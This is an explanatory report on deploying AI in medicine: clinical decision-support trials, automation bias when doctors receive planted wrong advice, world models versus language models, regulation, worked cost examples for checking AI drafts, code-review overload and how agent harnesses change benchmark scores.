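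Experts again rated the notes higher. The odds that they found the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers found no difference in how clinicians treated several conditions, including fever, high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

Part of the reason may be that clinicians often set the advice aside. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. In the first month of the earlier study, Penda found that clinicians were ignoring many good red alerts, so it coached them and showed them how many they left unresolved. The trial added no such incentives.

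The trial's 14 days may also have been too short. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the tool and believes she would have sent the child home without it. Such a child might not get visibly worse within two weeks, so the trial could miss the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also note that Penda's care was already relatively good, that the model has since been superseded, and that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

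Google is testing AMIE, a chatbot that talks to patients directly. AMIE interviewed people before primary care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in what Google Research calls its first step beyond synthetic scenarios. The study measured safety partly by how often a human supervisor had to interrupt. It had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better with AMIE. A randomised trial could show this, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one.

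### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Every system above relies on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how well this works. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

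Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors who received wrong recommendations lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

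The trial had no group working without recommendations, so some of the gap may reflect help from correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, and that showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help.

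Experience only partly protects radiologists from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. If we treat the radiologist as a verifier, the false acceptance rate could be as high as 80% for inexperienced readers and 55% for very experienced ones, although some of those mistakes may have been the readers' own.

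Wrong advice was common in both experiments. In Pakistan, the doctors who received it got it in half their cases, and in the mammogram experiment it came with 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed a run of correct suggestions. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated about 4% of red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Errors that rare do less harm in total, but they also give clinicians less reason to keep checking.

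Information about a model's reliability can help doctors review its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The three models may be better at spotting planted errors than mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, which they are more likely to share.

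### Nabla's case for world models

Nabla sells an AI scribe that writes notes, and it wants AI to take actions as well. It has an exclusive partnership with AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, and will get AMI's world models first. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founded Nabla and is still its chairman.

Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026) argues that language models are probabilistic and can struggle with deterministic reasoning, continuous data streams and simulating how a situation will change. It says world models could try out a decision before making it, combine audio, images and physiological signals, and give autonomous systems "a credible regulatory pathway". Nabla still expects to combine world models with language models and keep strong human oversight.

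The argument for world models is strongest for continuous data. A patient in intensive care is measured every second, and clinicians often need to predict how the patient will respond to a drug or a change of ventilator settings. World models are meant to make such predictions. Simple versions already work in some automated insulin pumps, which read a glucose sensor every few minutes and use a model to forecast the patient's glucose before adjusting the insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised several of these pumps. They control one quantity with one drug, and the sensor soon shows whether the forecast was right.

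Broader models would have to learn from patient records, where it is easy to mistake the effect of a treatment. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severely ill patients | 240 of 800 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 1,000 mildly ill patients | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All patients | 241 of 900 (27%) | 118 of 1,100 (11%) |

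The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but a model without data on how ill each patient was would predict that the drug more than doubles the risk of death. Training on outcomes instead of text does not remove this problem. Developers need either randomised trials or records of whatever guided the doctors' choices.

The claim about determinism is weaker. The V-JEPA 2 planner described earlier samples random movements, so it can choose different ones for the same picture. Engineers can make either kind of model repeatable by fixing its random choices and the conditions in which it runs. A world model's learned encodings are also hard to audit.

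The planned applications also do little to test the argument. HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance 'World Models' to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) lists coordinating referrals, scheduling, working within insurance limits and ordering laboratory tests before a visit. These tasks are mostly administrative and make little use of physiological signals. Ordinary software can check whether an appointment exists or an insurer covers a test.

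Nabla's announcement gives no results from a world model in patient care. The company's randomised evidence so far is for its scribe, which saves doctors some time. LeCun and LeBrun also aim for less than full autonomy in medicine. Offcall's *What Is a World Model?*, which introduces an interview with them, describes AI that supports doctors' judgment instead of replacing it.

### Specialised systems

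Another proposal is to replace general models with many narrow ones. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, claims to prove that general models are unsuited to medicine. One step compares the risk of a general model that does T tasks with that of a specialised model that does one:

general risk = T × (1 − P) × C

specialised risk = (1 − P′) × C

Here P and P′ are the two models' accuracies and C is the cost of an error. If a general model does ten tasks with 95% accuracy and a specialised model does one with 97%, the general model's risk is about 17 times as high. But a hospital that needs all ten tasks would need ten specialised models, and the general model's risk is only about 1.7 times their combined risk. That difference comes entirely from the assumption that specialised models are more accurate. The ratio does not depend on the cost of errors, because C cancels out, although Wasi claims that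 the ratio grows with that cost.

Wasi also argues that negative correlations between tasks make the training data of general models noisier. But in the paper's own formula, negative terms would lower the total variance, so the proof does not establish its conclusion.

A better argument for narrow systems is that developers can state exactly what a dosing program is for, collect enough test cases for that use, and replace the program without retesting everything else. A doctor can also check each part separately. But narrow systems cover fewer cases, as Penda found with its decision trees, and someone has to handle the cases that no single module covers, such as a patient whose heart drug harms her kidneys. AI Consult got its higher ratings with a general model and a carefully written prompt, and its design lets Penda swap in another model.

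### What regulators accept

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, each for a stated use and most of them for imaging. In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before it can be sold.

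These rules favour narrow systems and systems with a human reviewer. The exemption for advice assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so, but the trials with planted errors give reason to doubt that. Neither set of rules gives credit for a system's architecture, so a company seeking approval for a world model would still have to show that it was safe and effective for its intended use.

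Utah has gone further with a pilot in which AI prescribes medication autonomously. Owais Durrani, an emergency doctor interviewed by Offcall, agrees that the pilot addresses a real problem, because every week he sees patients who come to the emergency room after failing to get a routine refill. But he objects to removing doctors from the decision, since some refill requests involve more than renewing a prescription. A program can check the drug, the dose and the date of the last blood test against the patient's record, but the record won't include a new symptom if nobody has asked the patient about it.

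## Cost, time and the choice between the strategies

A program that renews prescriptions saves doctors' time, but it may let through a mistake that a doctor would have caught. To decide whether such a system is worthwhile, a hospital can estimate its average cost per case:

cost = D + C + e × L + u × H

D is the cost of drafting an answer, and C is the cost of checking it. A wrong answer gets past the check in a share e of cases, and L is the average loss from such an error. The system leaves a share u of cases unanswered, and H is the cost of having a person handle one of them.

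### Two invented examples

A ward manager spends five hours, worth $300, writing the monthly rota. Mistakes add an average of $20, so a rota costs $320. A language model could draft the rota instead, and a program could check it against the rules on rest and staffing, so the manager would only have to glance at the result.

In the other example, a doctor spends an hour, worth $150, summarising a long medical record. One summary in 100 contains a serious error, which costs $5,000 on average, so the average total cost per summary is $200. A language model's drafts contain such an error 5% of the time. To check a draft thoroughly, the doctor has to reread most of the record, which takes 50 minutes and catches four-fifths of the drafts with serious errors. A ten-minute check catches only a fifth of them.

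| Cost per case | Rota | Summary, full check | Summary, quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Check | $5 | $125 | $25 |
| Undetected errors | $5 | $50 | $200 |
| Unanswered cases | $32 | $10 | $10 |
| Total with AI | $43 | $187 | $237 |
| Total by hand | $320 | $200 | $200 |

The AI system saves $277 on a rota but only $13 on a fully checked summary. The quick check saves $100 of the doctor's time but adds $150 in error costs. A hospital could still be tempted by the quick check, because the saving appears in this year's budget, while the errors are discovered later and patients bear part of their cost.

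A core reliable enough to need no check would save another $5 on each rota and as much as $125 on each summary. New foundations are therefore worth most where checking is expensive. The full check pays for itself as long as more than about 3.1% of drafts are wrong. Below that, skipping it is cheaper, but at a 3% error rate patients would get three times as many wrong summaries as they do from doctors working by hand. The hospital would be wise to set a limit on errors, such as 1%, in addition to comparing costs. By the rule given earlier, it would need about 300 summaries in a row without a serious error to show that a system meets that limit.

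The formula has no term for architecture, so a language model that improved enough to pass this test would be worth as much to the hospital as a new kind of core.

### When people can't keep up with the checking

The full check works only if doctors spend 50 minutes on each summary. Software companies have already seen what can happen when drafts arrive faster than people can read them. Their developers submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews.

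*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a single company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

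| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

The code did not obviously get worse, since the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses many defects and does not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers can also undo a bad change more easily than a doctor can undo a treatment based on a wrong summary.

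Drafting also cost money. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%. The company put no limit on tool budgets and did not assign the tools at random, so other companies may gain less.

Automated review may not reduce the burden on the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI review had about as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not, though the most overloaded teams may also be the most likely to adopt it. Often, one person saves time on drafting and another has to check the work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort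 AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

AI-written code does not have to get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

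### Deploying now or waiting

Scaffolding is available now, and it works better when developers put a better model inside it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that a scaffold called SWE-agent solved 49.0% of a set of software problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Some of that gain may come from newer models having seen the public problems in training.

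New foundations will take longer to develop than checks around language models, and AMI Labs has given no date for a product. Supporters of new foundations worry that by the time these are ready, nobody will be able to switch. Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI, asks whether language models are "just a commercially viable local maximum". A local maximum is like the top of a small hill, where every step leads down even if there is a higher hill nearby. A hospital that has trained its staff and signed contracts around a language model may find each new patch cheaper than starting again, and could end up relying on a system that nobody can certify.

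The summary example gives a rough idea of when this matters. Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 summaries a year, and a new core will arrive in five years that makes serious errors in only 1% of cases without any check. Using a language model until then saves $65,000. If that choice makes the hospital switch late, each year of delay costs $125,000 in unnecessary checking, so a delay of just over six months would cancel the saving. If the new core has only a one in five chance of arriving, the expected loss from each year of delay is a fifth as large, so the delay would have to exceed two and a half years.

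For the rota, waiting makes no sense, because the language model saves $277 each time and a new core could add very little.

The argument about certification also depends on the task. For summarization, a new core would be no easier to certify than a language model, because nobody has a formal definition of a good summary.

### Whether better models make scaffolding obsolete

Developers call the software around a model a harness. They often add parts to make up for something the model does badly, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind those parts become outdated as models improve. For example, Floyd, a commentator on AI products, reports that Anthropic removed a planning step because a new model no longer needed it.

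If this were true of harnesses in general, the choice of harness should matter less for stronger models. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a simple harness with a more elaborate one on 300 software problems and found that the gap narrowed as Alibaba's Qwen models improved, but did not narrow steadily with DeepSeek's models. The paper suggests that models of middling strength benefit most from a complex harness, because weak models can't use it and strong ones often don't need it.

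*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports Starace's comparison of five models in three harnesses on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks mentioned earlier. The choice of harness changed a model's score by as much as 28 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend on it less, but on the harder tasks the most capable model gained the most.

In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models handled 156 cases under banking conduct rules in each of five harnesses. One Qwen model complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer, the best result of the four. When it had to find the rules by searching, it complied in 82.1%, the worst result. Another model did about equally well in every harness. A bank that tested these models in only one harness could therefore choose the wrong model. Even the best combination of model and harness failed in about one case in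 16.

Miessler argues in *The Answer to the Harness Question* that the parts of a harness that specify how a model should work lose value as models improve, while the parts that specify what the user wants keep or gain value. If a particular ward never schedules two new nurses together, for example, someone still has to record that rule, however good the model is.

The same is true of records and audits. As drafts improve, an expensive check may no longer be worth the money, but the hospital can find that out only if it keeps auditing a sample. New foundations need surrounding software too. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate, auditable code carries out actions such as searching.

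These lasting parts also make lock-in less likely. A hospital with a written specification and a few hundred graded cases can test any new core against them before deciding whether to switch.

### One model, two scores

Even the strongest models' performance can depend heavily on their harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

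In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. Each harness produced its best score at a different reasoning setting. At the setting that produced 99.9% in OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and cost more than twice as much to run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

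OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

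So changing the surrounding software can greatly change what the same model achieves. But the better harness helped Astra by letting it retain information, and did not check its answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that verifiers or human reviewers can make a model safe.

The result also weakens one argument for new foundations, LeCun's claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Astra wrote the games' rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In OpenAI's harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. When another harness let it run code, it wrote programs to solve mazes and to compare its predictions with what happened. A strong model can therefore build some of its own scaffolding.

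None of this shows that Astra would be reliable in a hospital. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. A wrong move only adds a few actions, so a player can learn the rules by making mistakes, which a doctor can't do with a patient's dose. Since the score measures efficiency, 99.9% does not mean that the model fails once in 1,000 attempts.

### Funding for each strategy

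Investors and governments have put large sums into new foundations. AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised its $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Odyssey, another developer of world models, raised €267 million from investors including Amazon. The Canadian and German commitments to LawZero, described earlier, total roughly 300 million Canadian dollars.

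Spending plans for language models are far larger. Floyd cites a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, and more than $400 billion planned over three years for OpenAI's Stargate project. The Stargate figure is almost 400 times what AMI raised, but that ratio isn't a comparison of the two strategies. Stargate's money is for data centres that train and run models, and it was only planned, whereas AMI's investors had already committed their money. Much of the cost of scaffolding is the time of reviewers and other staff at the companies that use it, and totals for that are hard to find.

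These sums also don't show which strategy is right, since investors may care more about the size of a market than about reliability in medicine. Some invest in both strategies. Amazon, for example, sells automated checks for chatbots and has invested in Odyssey.

### Pursuing both, and when to change course

Even the developers of new foundations mostly expect to use them alongside current models, as LawZero plans to do with Scientist AI. Eve Bodnia of Logical Intelligence says in an announcement reported by SpaceDaily that no single class of model will be enough.

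Pursuing both strategies is also a reasonable response to uncertainty. Hospitals and companies can deploy scaffolding now where checks take little time and money, while funders pay for research on new cores where checks take a lot of both and measurements exist to train on, as in intensive care. The main drawback is the demand on experts' time, because the doctors who could grade test cases for a new core are often the same people who check the language model's drafts.

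Funders should move research money towards a new core if it makes fewer undetected errors than a language model on the same unseen cases, with the same tools and at the same coverage. Someone other than the core's maker should run the comparison. *MedicalHarness* (2026) holds the model, tasks and time limits fixed while changing the harness, and a funder could instead fix the harness and change the core. If the language model did equally well, the money would be better spent on specifications and checks.

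Winning that comparison would not be enough to justify deploying a new core. In the summary example, the core could beat the language model and still exceed the 1% limit, so doctors should keep checking its drafts until it passes the longer test.

Evidence that the checkers miss too many errors should also be grounds for stopping a deployment. The hospital could measure this by having a second doctor reread a sample of the summaries the first approved. With the figures above, the AI system costs more than writing summaries by hand once the first doctor misses more than about a quarter of the wrong drafts. The hospital should then give doctors more time to check the drafts or have them go back to writing the summaries themselves.
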